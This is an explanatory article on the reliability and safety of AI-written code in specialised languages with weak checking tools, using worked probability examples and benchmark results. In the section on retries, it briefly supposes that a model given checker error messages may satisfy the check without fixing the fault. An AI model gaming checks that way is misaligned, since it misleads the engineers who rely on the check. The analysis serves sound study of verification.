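# AI-written code in specialised programming languages with weak checking tools: safety and reliability

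## Specialised languages and the checks that code normally passes

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming or configuration language made for one kind of task, such as controlling machines or describing cloud servers. *Domain Specific Languages* (Fowler and Parsons, 2010) describes DSLs as small languages that each deal with one aspect of a system, unlike general-purpose languages such as Python or Java. The distinction is not sharp, and some DSLs are large. AI coding assistants learned mostly from public code in general-purpose languages, but people now use them to write DSL code too. The assistants can make more mistakes in a DSL because their training data included little code in it, and the language may have few tools that would reject a mistake before the program runs.

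### Five languages

Structured Text is one of the standard languages for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and drive motors, conveyors and grippers. A PLC repeats its program in short cycles called scans, in which it reads the inputs, computes and sets the outputs. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the language, but manufacturers have their own dialects. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting and Rummel, 2025) reports that current models can write standard-compatible code without adaptation, but lack information about the specific function blocks (ready-made components) that a real project uses.

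Verilog is a language for describing digital chips. A Verilog file sets out registers, wires and logic that all operate at once, and other tools turn it into a circuit. With Terraform, a developer writes files that state which cloud servers, networks and permissions should exist, and the tool creates them. This practice is called infrastructure as code. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to rules written in their code. The owners of a smart contract usually cannot edit it after release.

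Many companies also have in-house languages that no outsider has seen. Chand and Kuntz (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, describe one at BMW Financial Services. Developers declare financial products and their attributes in a few lines, and a generator expands them into much longer Java and TypeScript code for each regional market. No public dataset of the language exists, so the team wrote the 774 training examples by hand.

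Researchers call a language low-resource if there is little public code for a model to learn from, and no-resource if there is almost none. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports that in July 2025 GitHub had 21.5 million public repositories for Python, 22,200 for Racket (low-resource) and 400 for MoonBit, a new language that the paper treats as no-resource. The paper uses MoonBit and Gleam, both new general-purpose languages, to stand in for proprietary languages, which outsiders cannot study.

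### From parser to proof

A check is anything that can reject a program before use. An undetected error is a fault in a program that has passed every check its makers applied. A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs it lets through.

The weakest check is the parser, which tests whether the text obeys the language's grammar. It catches a missing bracket or an invented keyword, but not errors in what the program does. A type checker or schema checker also compares names and kinds of value against what is allowed, so it can reject a misspelt setting or a word where a number belongs. Terraform's `validate` command works at this level. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it checks syntax, internal consistency, attribute names and value types, but does not contact remote services.

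A linter searches code for known bad patterns, such as a password in plain text, and finds only the patterns on its list. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes an otherwise flawless Terraform file that names an outdated machine image (the template from which a cloud server starts). The file passes linting but fails when the provider tries to build the server.

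That failure is at least obvious. *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code* (Mora, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious one in UCLID5, a rarely used language for modelling systems and proving properties of them. The paper's tool produced a model of a traffic light at a pedestrian crossing that passed every compiler check but had one wrong keyword. The model declared the pedestrian with `var`, which marks something inside the system, instead of `input`, which marks something outside the system's control. As a result, the traffic light in the model could control whether a pedestrian was there.

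To catch an error of that sort, someone has to compare what the program does with what it was meant to do. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output, which requires a test oracle, meaning some source for the correct output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge whether that is right, the tester has to know that century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, and this knowledge has to come from outside the program. Tests also cover only the inputs that someone tried. For some DSLs, ordinary unit tests hardly apply at all. The BMW files, for example, are input for a generator rather than programs that run, so evaluation of such languages relies on whether the files parse, whether the generator accepts them and what experts think.

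Simulation runs the program against a model of its surroundings. A Verilog testbench feeds signals to a simulated circuit, and a PLC simulator moves virtual conveyors and returns virtual sensor readings. This reveals timing and interaction errors that appear only when the surroundings respond to the program. Simulation covers only the conditions someone chose to simulate, and a faulty program can pass if the model of the machine is wrong.

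Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Model checking does this by exploring the program's possible states. *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, a page of the Solidity manual, describes the language's built-in model checker. The developer writes `require` for conditions that the tool may assume and `assert` for conditions that must always hold. The tool tries to prove every assertion and, where one can fail, may return a counterexample that shows how. It also looks for division by zero, out-of-bounds access and transfers with insufficient funds. A proof covers every input that the assumptions allow, which tests almost never do. But Security Alliance's *formal verification* guide warns that verification is useless if the specification is wrong. Solvers can also run out of time on hard problems.

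The ranking of checks from parser to proof is only rough, since a proof of something trivial catches less than a good set of tests. Human review, the remaining check, has no fixed place in the ranking because its strength depends on who reads the code and how much they have to read.

### Weak tooling as a matter of degree

None of the four public languages lacks strong checks altogether.

| Language | Checks available | What holds them back |
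|---|---|---|
| Verilog | Compiler, simulation, formal property checking | Time and specialist labour |
| Solidity | Compiler, tests, built-in model checker | Someone must write the properties |
| Terraform | `validate`, `plan`, policy rules | Someone must turn intentions into rules |
| Structured Text | Compiler, simulation, model checking | Vendor dialects; each machine needs its own model |
| Company-internal language | Parser, generator, expert review | Outside tool-makers do not support it |

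Chip design has perhaps the most developed checking culture in the table. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 qualified participants, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Even so, first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip works without a costly second attempt, continues to decline. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) put it at 14 percent of projects, the lowest level in two decades. Formal property checking is available, but many projects don't use it. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, on an earlier edition of the survey, reports its use in 35 percent of designs.

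Solidity's compiler has included its model checker since 2019, according to *SolCMC*, a paper on the tool, so developers already have access to it, but they must do the work of specifying what the contract should guarantee. Terraform has a similar gap. Its `plan` command goes beyond `validate` by checking the files in the context of a particular run, yet *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate class of "intent errors" for infrastructure that is technically valid but not what the user asked for, such as when a necessary resource is missing.

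Structured Text seems to have weaker publicly available checking tools than Verilog, Terraform and Solidity. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which assembled automatic checks for 18 domain-specific languages, could reuse existing evaluation methods for those three but had to rebuild the validator for Structured Text. The rebuilt validator inspects interfaces and properties, whereas the Verilog one simulates the circuit. Factories have vendor simulators and model checkers, but a model checker for one dialect of Structured Text may not help with another.

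### Why scarce examples lead to guessing

A language model writes code as it writes prose, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on patterns in its training text, and the software picks one, usually one of the most probable. This procedure doesn't check the code against the target language's grammar or manual unless an engineer adds a tool that does, for example by sending a compiler's error messages back to the model for another attempt. This arrangement is known as a checker in the loop.

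A model trained on millions of examples of a programming language usually ranks a valid continuation as the most probable, but with only a few hundred examples, patterns from a better-known language can outweigh the right ones. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) measured a similar effect in human languages. At points where a token from the wrong language was among the candidates, that token was the most probable one 57 percent of the time, although a token from the right language was among the top three in 99 percent of cases. Code in a low-resource language may also go wrong because the model ranks the right option too low, though this measurement does not show it. In a no-resource language, the right option may not be near the top.

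Several studies show this borrowing in practice. Mora and colleagues asked two 2024 OpenAI models for UCLID5 code 660 times without special help. None of the outputs parsed, and they resembled different languages at different times. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) collects similar cases. Models asked for Hazel, a small research language, borrowed syntax and library functions from OCaml and Elm. Gemma-3 27B, asked for Triton, a language for graphics processors, used `a[index]` notation, which Triton does not allow. The more capable o1 and o3 did not make that mistake, so stronger models may be able to write languages that weaker ones cannot. Borrowing also often works, which is part of the problem. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that a model can compute a cube's volume in MoonBit with a line that is also valid Java or Rust.

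A parser usually rejects syntax that a language model has borrowed from another language, but it can accept valid syntax used with the other language's meaning. Zhou and colleagues use the term "syntactic deception" for a DSL that looks like a familiar language but behaves differently. Their example is Verilog-A, which shares Verilog's module declarations and general layout but describes continuous voltages and currents rather than digital logic. Language models also confuse versions of the same language. When asked for SysML v2, a notation for modelling systems, they often produce fragments in the style of version 1. More public code in the old version would make this worse.

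*AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025), published by Microsoft, which sells a coding assistant, lists several causes of models' errors in domain-specific languages (DSLs). Models have had little exposure to DSLs, which often have control structures, assignment operators or type systems that differ from those of mainstream languages. When a model cannot supply the right symbol, it invents a function or substitutes a concept from elsewhere. Many DSLs also lack the type definitions, linters and language servers (programs that show errors in the editor as someone types) that an assistant could use to check its code. Microsoft states that accuracy on DSLs often starts below 20 percent and can reach 85 percent once developers supply curated examples and explicit rules. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (2024), which covers low-resource languages and DSLs, also names scarce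 data and the need for specialised tools as the main difficulties.

A model has even less to base its guess on when the code is internal to a company. Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026) calls the result the "closest-match trap". When asked to use an unknown in-house login library, a model typically gives no warning that the library is unfamiliar. It follows the pattern of the nearest public library, using in-house function names from the prompt or nearby files. A colleague who knows the library would probably notice this in one file, but it is harder to notice across twenty files from a single session, according to the article.

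### A gripper that lifts too early

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a benchmark with simulated factory equipment, give an example in which the language itself is not the problem. A program has to pick up a workpiece. In Structured Text a bare version might read as follows (the half-second is only for illustration):

```
GripClose := TRUE;
WaitTimer(IN := GripClose, PT := T#500ms);
LiftUp := WaitTimer.Q;
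```

1. The controller commands the gripper to close and starts a timer.
2. The jaws move. On most days they hold the workpiece after, say, 300 milliseconds.
3. At 500 milliseconds the timer ends and the lift rises with the workpiece.
4. One day the jaws need 700 milliseconds, still within the range that the equipment's specification permits. The lift rises at 500 all the same and leaves the workpiece behind.

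The program passes the parser and the type checker. It also passes a test for "close, then lift", because the commands come in that order. A simulation catches the error only if it includes a slow gripper. With a model checker, the result depends on the property being checked. It would confirm that the lift never starts before the close command, but would find a counterexample to "the lift never starts unless the sensor reports a held workpiece". The program treats a command as if it were its result, and only a check that includes the state of the gripper or the workpiece can expose that mistake. The fix is one line, `LiftUp := PartHeld;`, where `PartHeld` is the sensor signal.

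### Unreliable code and unsafe code

If that sensor breaks, the repaired program waits for ever and the production line stops. This is a reliability failure, because the code does not do its job. Code is unsafe when it can cause harm. The timer version could do so if the jaws had only half closed and the workpiece fell from a height. Kim and colleagues score safety and reliability separately because a run can complete its task while breaking a safety rule, or fail without breaking one.

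Faulty code in a factory can damage equipment or injure people. A fault in a chip design costs money if the manufacturer has to remake the chip, and may cause physical harm if the chip goes into a car. Solidity programs hold money, and an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to take it before anyone can respond. Faults in Terraform files typically harm security. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) cites hard-coded secrets and overly permissive access policies among the recurring faults in such files. A configuration with those faults can run reliably and pass every test of whether the system works, while still letting strangers read the customer database.

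## The theoretical argument: how weak checks let errors through

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 300 of them are wrong. A check accepts all 700 correct programs and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones, so 30 wrong programs get through. About 4 percent of the 730 accepted programs are then wrong. If the check rejects only 20 percent of the wrong programs, 240 get through and about 26 percent of the accepted programs are wrong, which is only slightly below the 30 percent without any check.

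In general, let e be the share of programs that are wrong, f the check's false acceptance rate, and t the share of correct programs that it accepts. Then:

wrong share among accepted programs = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t)

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to understand in odds. The odds that an accepted program is wrong are the odds before the check multiplied by f/t. A check that rejects correct and wrong programs equally often leaves the odds unchanged, even if it rejects half of all programs. In the example, a check that catches 90 percent of errors but also rejects half of the correct programs leaves about 8 percent of accepted programs wrong, rather than 4 percent.

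| Programs wrong before the check | Wrong among accepted, if the check catches 90% of errors | If it catches 50% | If it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 76% |

The bottom row roughly matches Microsoft's figures for accuracy on DSLs before developers supply examples and rules, and the top row roughly matches its figures afterwards. Languages with scarce training data are lower in the table, and those with missing tools are further to the right, so a team that switches from Python to an in-house language may move both down and to the right.

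In the formula, e and f are fixed, but in practice both vary from task to task. This variation matters most when a tool is allowed to try again.

### Retrying until the check passes

When a check rejects a program, many coding tools generate another. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on 100 easy tasks and 5 percent of the time on 100 hard ones. The check accepts every correct program and rejects 80 percent of incorrect ones.

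1. On the first attempt, the easy tasks yield 90 correct programs and 2 wrong ones that pass. The hard tasks yield 5 correct programs and 19 wrong ones that pass. Of 116 accepted programs, 21 are wrong, or 18 percent.
2. There are 84 tasks left without an accepted program, and 76 of them are hard. A second attempt at these yields, on average, about 11 correct programs and 15 wrong ones that pass.
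3. If the tool keeps going until all 200 tasks have an accepted program, about 81 of the programs are wrong, or 41 percent.

The check stays equally good throughout, but rejected tasks are more likely to be hard, so later attempts fall mostly on tasks where the model is usually wrong. Each attempt at a hard task has a 5 percent chance of producing a correct program and a 19 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about 79 percent of hard tasks end with a wrong program. If all 200 tasks had the same average difficulty, the share of passing programs that are wrong would stay at 18 percent however long the tool kept trying.

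Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger hidden set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. As in the example, most tasks were either easy or hard, with few in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the paper classes 58 percent of tasks as easy and gives success rates of 87 percent on easy tasks and 13 percent on hard ones. The check caught 75 percent of errors. With those values, the calculation above implies that about 16 percent of accepted programs are wrong after one attempt and 28 percent after unlimited retries.

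When checks let errors through, a weak model cannot always match a strong one by retrying. No number of retries is enough if the weak model's programs that pass the checks are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

The paper also weighs the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four AI models in the experiment, even if computing was free. When it was ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts in the paper's theoretical model was zero for almost every AI model. The paper does not give the ratio for any real deployment, but it is probably above ten for a smart contract that holds customers' money.

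Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, supplies an exact formula. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, the chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p).

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, S rises towards a ceiling of a/s. For the hard tasks above, that ceiling is 0.05/0.24, or about 21 percent. Raising it to 90 percent by improving only the check would require a check that catches about 99.4 percent of errors.

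The same paper shows how uneven difficulty can be in real data. On a mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B's attempts were correct 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The real figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Some checks let fewer errors through. Iyengar found that the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, rarely accepted wrong programs. But strict checks can also reject correct programs. When real software was repaired with a single attempt per task, filtering the results with a model-based check lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the check discarded correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

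Most earlier work on choosing among many attempts assumed an accurate check, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) studies one remedy: giving up on tasks that look unsolvable and using the attempts on others. This also reduces computing, since wrong answers were longer than correct ones in every workload the paper examined. But someone then has to write the abandoned programs by hand, and in a rare language there may be many of them.

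These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That assumption fails when the model is given the checker's error message before it tries again. Suppose the message raises the success rate on hard tasks from 5 to 50 percent for every later attempt. All 200 tasks then end with an accepted program, and about 17 percent of the programs are wrong, slightly less than after the first attempt. But the message could also help the model satisfy the check without fixing the fault. If the success rates stay at their original values and the check catches only 40 percent of errors on later attempts, about 46 percent of the final programs are wrong. We can't tell from the theory which of these will happen.

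### Mistakes that the code and its tests have in common

The false acceptance rate also depends on where the test's expected answers come from. In the gripper example from the previous section, a model that takes "close, then lift" to mean the order of two commands may write the version with the fixed half-second delay, and a test written by the same model is likely to confirm that delay. The program would then pass any number of similar tests. The same can happen when a model writes both a controller and the formal properties used to check it.

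The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy source for a program's expected output. Older test generators such as EvoSuite avoid it by recording what the program does now and treating that as correct. The resulting tests can detect later changes but not faults that are already there. *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a literature review, concludes that an oracle's independence comes almost entirely from its source. An assertion taken from a requirements document can look identical to one taken from the code under test.

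Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that when a model generated tests after generating faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault and detected 14 percent of faults. Tests generated independently of the code detected 25 percent, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). Independence helped, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The second paper adds that a test with a wrong expectation still runs the faulty lines, so it counts towards coverage, the usual measure of how much of the code the tests exercise.

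*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar result for models asked to write tests for buggy code. On average, 3.8 percent of the tests confirmed the bug as correct behaviour and 3.0 percent exposed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to write more tests that confirmed the bug.

A numerical example shows why extra tests may not help. Suppose 30 percent of programs are wrong and half of those errors come from misreading the task. The model's own tests catch none of the misreadings and 80 percent of the other errors. The tests then accept 60 percent of the wrong programs (the false acceptance rate), and about 20 percent of accepted programs are wrong. If the tests had caught 80 percent of all errors, about 8 percent of accepted programs would be wrong. Even if extra tests caught all the errors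 that weren't misreadings, about 18 percent of accepted programs would still be wrong.

Deriving the tests from the requirements, without showing the model the code, should help. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, did this for known bugs in real software, and the resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. How technical or ambiguous a requirement was had no detectable effect on accuracy. Ma and Eisty suggest that accuracy depended more on how specific the required behaviour was and how well the model's training data covered it. If so, a model trained on little material from a specialised field will also write weaker oracles for it.

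Another option is to have someone else do the work. Engineers tried this with people long before language models, using a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. A version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, so two independent versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson published a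 reply. Later experiments by other groups confirmed the result.

Programmers can make the same mistake because they had the same training or read the same ambiguous sentence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that even if the programmers had nothing in common, their versions would tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then has a failure rate of 0.5 percent. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many. Hard tasks make retrying less effective in the same way.

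Language models have more in common than human programmers usually do, since they learn from much the same public text. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages. Mixing models helped somewhat, since programs from different models varied more than programs from a single model, but the programs still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

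The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions rather than code. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

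This limits how well one model can review another's work. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of them got past at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51 to 53 percent. On a set of hard science questions, however, the same step cut false acceptances by a quarter, so extra judges are sometimes worth using.

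*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that LLM judges were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) planted realistic errors in 100 programs in COBOL, an old business language, and found that judges had particular trouble noticing omissions, such as a missing status check after a call. The fault in the gripper program is also an omission, in this case a missing sensor check.

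*Verification Trap* (2026) argues that a check should be judged by whether its evidence is independent of whatever made the generator fail. A compiler does well by this standard because its grammar rules don't come from the model, but it can't check whether the program does what it is meant to do. Suppose 30 percent of programs are wrong at the start and two checks each miss 20 percent of errors. If the checks are independent, together they miss 4 percent of errors, and under 2 percent of accepted programs are wrong. If both miss the same errors, together they still miss 20 percent, and 8 percent of accepted programs are wrong.

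### How much a clean test run proves

Even with a perfect oracle, tests only sample a program's behaviour. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. The chance that it passes all n tests drawn at random from those inputs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure, and 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6/p.

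A tester therefore needs 3,000 clean tests to support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and 30,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. Twenty clean tests support only a rate below about 14 percent.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure, which would pass a program with a failure rate of p or more at most 5 percent of the time (its false acceptance rate). How far to trust a program that passed also depends on how often its source produces bad programs. If 80 percent of a model's programs fail at rate p and the rest never fail, about one in six of the programs that pass will have failure rate p.

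Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists conditions for the 3/p rule that are easy to overlook:

- The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. A new user whose data occasionally contained that combination would see failures that years of clean records gave no hint of.
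- The tester must notice every failure. If the oracle notices only half of them, the tester needs 6/p clean tests.
- Each run must be independent of the one before. Industrial controllers often keep timers and counters from one scan to the next, so a single test may have to be a whole sequence of scans from a known starting state.

The first condition is the difficult one for the gripper. Thirty thousand clean cycles with a new gripper don't show that a worn one, which closes more slowly, will also run cleanly.

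A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out statistically except to run the repaired program for a long time. A model that rewrites a whole file in response to one failed test has produced a new program, so the earlier clean runs provide little evidence that it is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, after 1,000 hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge can expect only a 50 percent chance of another 1,000.

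Confirming the very low failure rates that some safety standards require would take an impractical amount of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

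N-version programming could make software much more reliable if the versions failed independently, but testers can't establish that independence either. With independent failures, one run per second and a majority vote, three versions that each fail once in a million runs would produce a wrong result in about one hour in a hundred million. In an example from Butler and Finelli, versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who inferred independence from that would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Several versions may still be better than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton, which found useful gains even without independence.

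Most specialised code doesn't need anything like those failure rates. A team would need about 600 realistic deployments to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fault in a Terraform file that appears in one deployment out of 200. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible if the team can automate it.

### Better models and simpler languages

One objection is that models keep improving. If only 1 percent of programs are wrong, even a check that catches 20 percent of errors leaves just 0.8 percent of accepted programs wrong. For code that is easy to correct later, this may well be good enough, and improving the check would make little difference.

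However, the errors that remain tend to be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on the HumanEval tasks and found that the tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent. The share of accepted programs that are wrong then falls from about 12 percent with the weak model to 3 percent with the strong one. This improvement agrees with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often. But if the tests had accepted only 1.5 percent of the strong model's wrong programs, the share would have fallen to 0.2 percent.

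The effect should be stronger where the only check is a parser. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 programs wrong, 20 through invalid syntax and 10 through misreading the task. The parser rejects the 20, and 10 of the 80 accepted programs are wrong. A better model learns the syntax and gets those 20 right, but still misreads the other 10 tasks. Its error rate drops from 30 to 10 percent, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong drops only from 12.5 to 10 percent.

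Human review can weaken for a different reason, since people who rarely find a fault may stop looking carefully. If 30 percent of programs are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, about 8 percent of accepted programs are wrong. If a better model lowers the error rate to 10 percent, the share of accepted programs that are wrong will still be lower than before as long as reviewers catch more than about 23 percent of the errors. Experiments would have to show whether reviewers' attention falls that far, but a moderate loss would probably not cancel the gain.

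A better reply is that some restricted DSLs can be easier to check than Python. They may have no unbounded loops, no dynamic memory and few ways to interact with the outside world. Some errors are then impossible to write, and a tool can sometimes examine every case. A controller with ten on/off inputs and four on/off memory cells has 16,384 possible combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* accepts exhaustive testing as adequate for relatively simple systems that run one deterministic process at a time to completion, but not for systems with several threads. Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for their one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 months rather than a million years.

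Such a check also removes the problem with retrying. If f is zero, every accepted program is correct, and a model that is right 5 percent of the time needs about 20 attempts. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument for this reason. So a company that designs its own language has good reason to keep it small, and a weak model with a complete checker could be safer than a strong model with only a parser.

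Programs in small languages can still be hard to check, though. Adding a single 32-bit counter to the controller above raises the number of combinations to 70 trillion, which would take more than two years to check at a million per second. Model checkers avoid much of this work by treating many states together, but they can still run out of time or memory. A Terraform file may be simple, but its effect depends on the cloud provider's software, which the checker doesn't analyse.

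And f is zero only for the property someone wrote down. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that qualified. The traffic-light model in the previous section is small enough to check completely, but the result would not apply to a real crossing because the model uses the wrong keyword.

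## Benchmarks of models in rare and unfamiliar languages

The fairest way to measure the effect of a rare language is to keep the tasks the same and change only the language. Two 2026 papers tested GPT-5.4 on one such set of tasks, 80 short programming problems, in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave the model the language's documentation and a single attempt, and it solved two of the 80. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let it work as an agent that could edit files, run its code and try again, and it solved 79.

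### Real DSLs in a single attempt

Zhou and colleagues published the newest figures in November 2026. In their benchmark, seven models attempted tasks in 18 real DSLs, with one attempt per task and no examples. On average, 31 percent of the programs passed the language's own parser or compiler, and 12 percent did what the task required. Verilog was one of the easier languages, with an average of 42 percent correct and 68 percent for the strongest model. In Structured Text, the best model solved 12 of 31 tasks. No model solved any task in Nextflow (pipelines for biological data), OpenQASM 3 (quantum circuits) or UFL (equations for physical simulations).

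The choice of language accounted for 77 percent of the variation in correctness, and the choice of model for 8 percent. These figures don't show that the model hardly matters, because the 77 percent also includes differences between languages in the tasks and in the strictness of the checks. The benchmark also left out closed frontier models such as GPT and Claude, and five of its seven models are small enough to run on a single machine.

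Models got little help from a language's resemblance to a familiar one. Zhou and colleagues examined four properties of languages and found that failure was most closely linked to the amount of specialist vocabulary and language-specific functions a language requires (a correlation of −0.51). That estimate is very uncertain because it covers only 18 languages, and there are exceptions. Behavior Tree XML, a notation for robot behaviour, needs little specialist knowledge and looks like ordinary XML, yet under 1 percent of the programs were correct. The models could write valid XML but arranged the conditions and actions incorrectly.

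Particle physicists still depend on FORM, a language from 1984 for manipulating very long algebraic expressions. Some of its rules contradict habits from other languages. For example, a line that seems to add a term to a running total can replace the total instead. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, gave models 100 written instructions and one attempt at each. Without documentation, none of them produced a valid program, including the largest, with 756 billion parameters. When the prompt included about 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, 65 percent of the best general model's programs ran, though far fewer gave the reference answer.

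Results varied by type of task. The three strongest models did fairly well even without the guide on 32 self-contained problems that resemble ordinary symbolic programming. They solved seven to nine of the 22 problems in this set that have a single correct output. The best general model scored 76 percent with the guide on 664 fully specified computations.

Chargeishvili also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The model solved 98 percent of the 664 computations without the guide. A version trained only on fully specified computations did almost as well on those, but only 29 percent of its programs for the 100 looser instructions ran, compared with 83 percent for the full version. A company could copy this approach cheaply, but only if its language has a working interpreter, because Chargeishvili ran each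 candidate program through FORM and discarded those that failed.

### Agents that can run their code

Sharma and colleagues tested agents in four esoteric languages, which are strange by design: Brainfuck; Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count; and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. Each agent could run its code locally any number of times and had three chances to submit each solution. A solution counted only if it passed all six hidden tests.

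| Agent | Average over four esoteric languages | Brainfuck alone | SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 99.7% | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 15.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 6.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 5.0% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 5.0% | 76.8% |

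The six agents' scores differ by at most 7 points on the Python benchmark but by as much as 88 points in the esoteric languages. A company that chooses a coding assistant by its scores in mainstream languages could therefore choose one that does very badly in the specialised language it uses.

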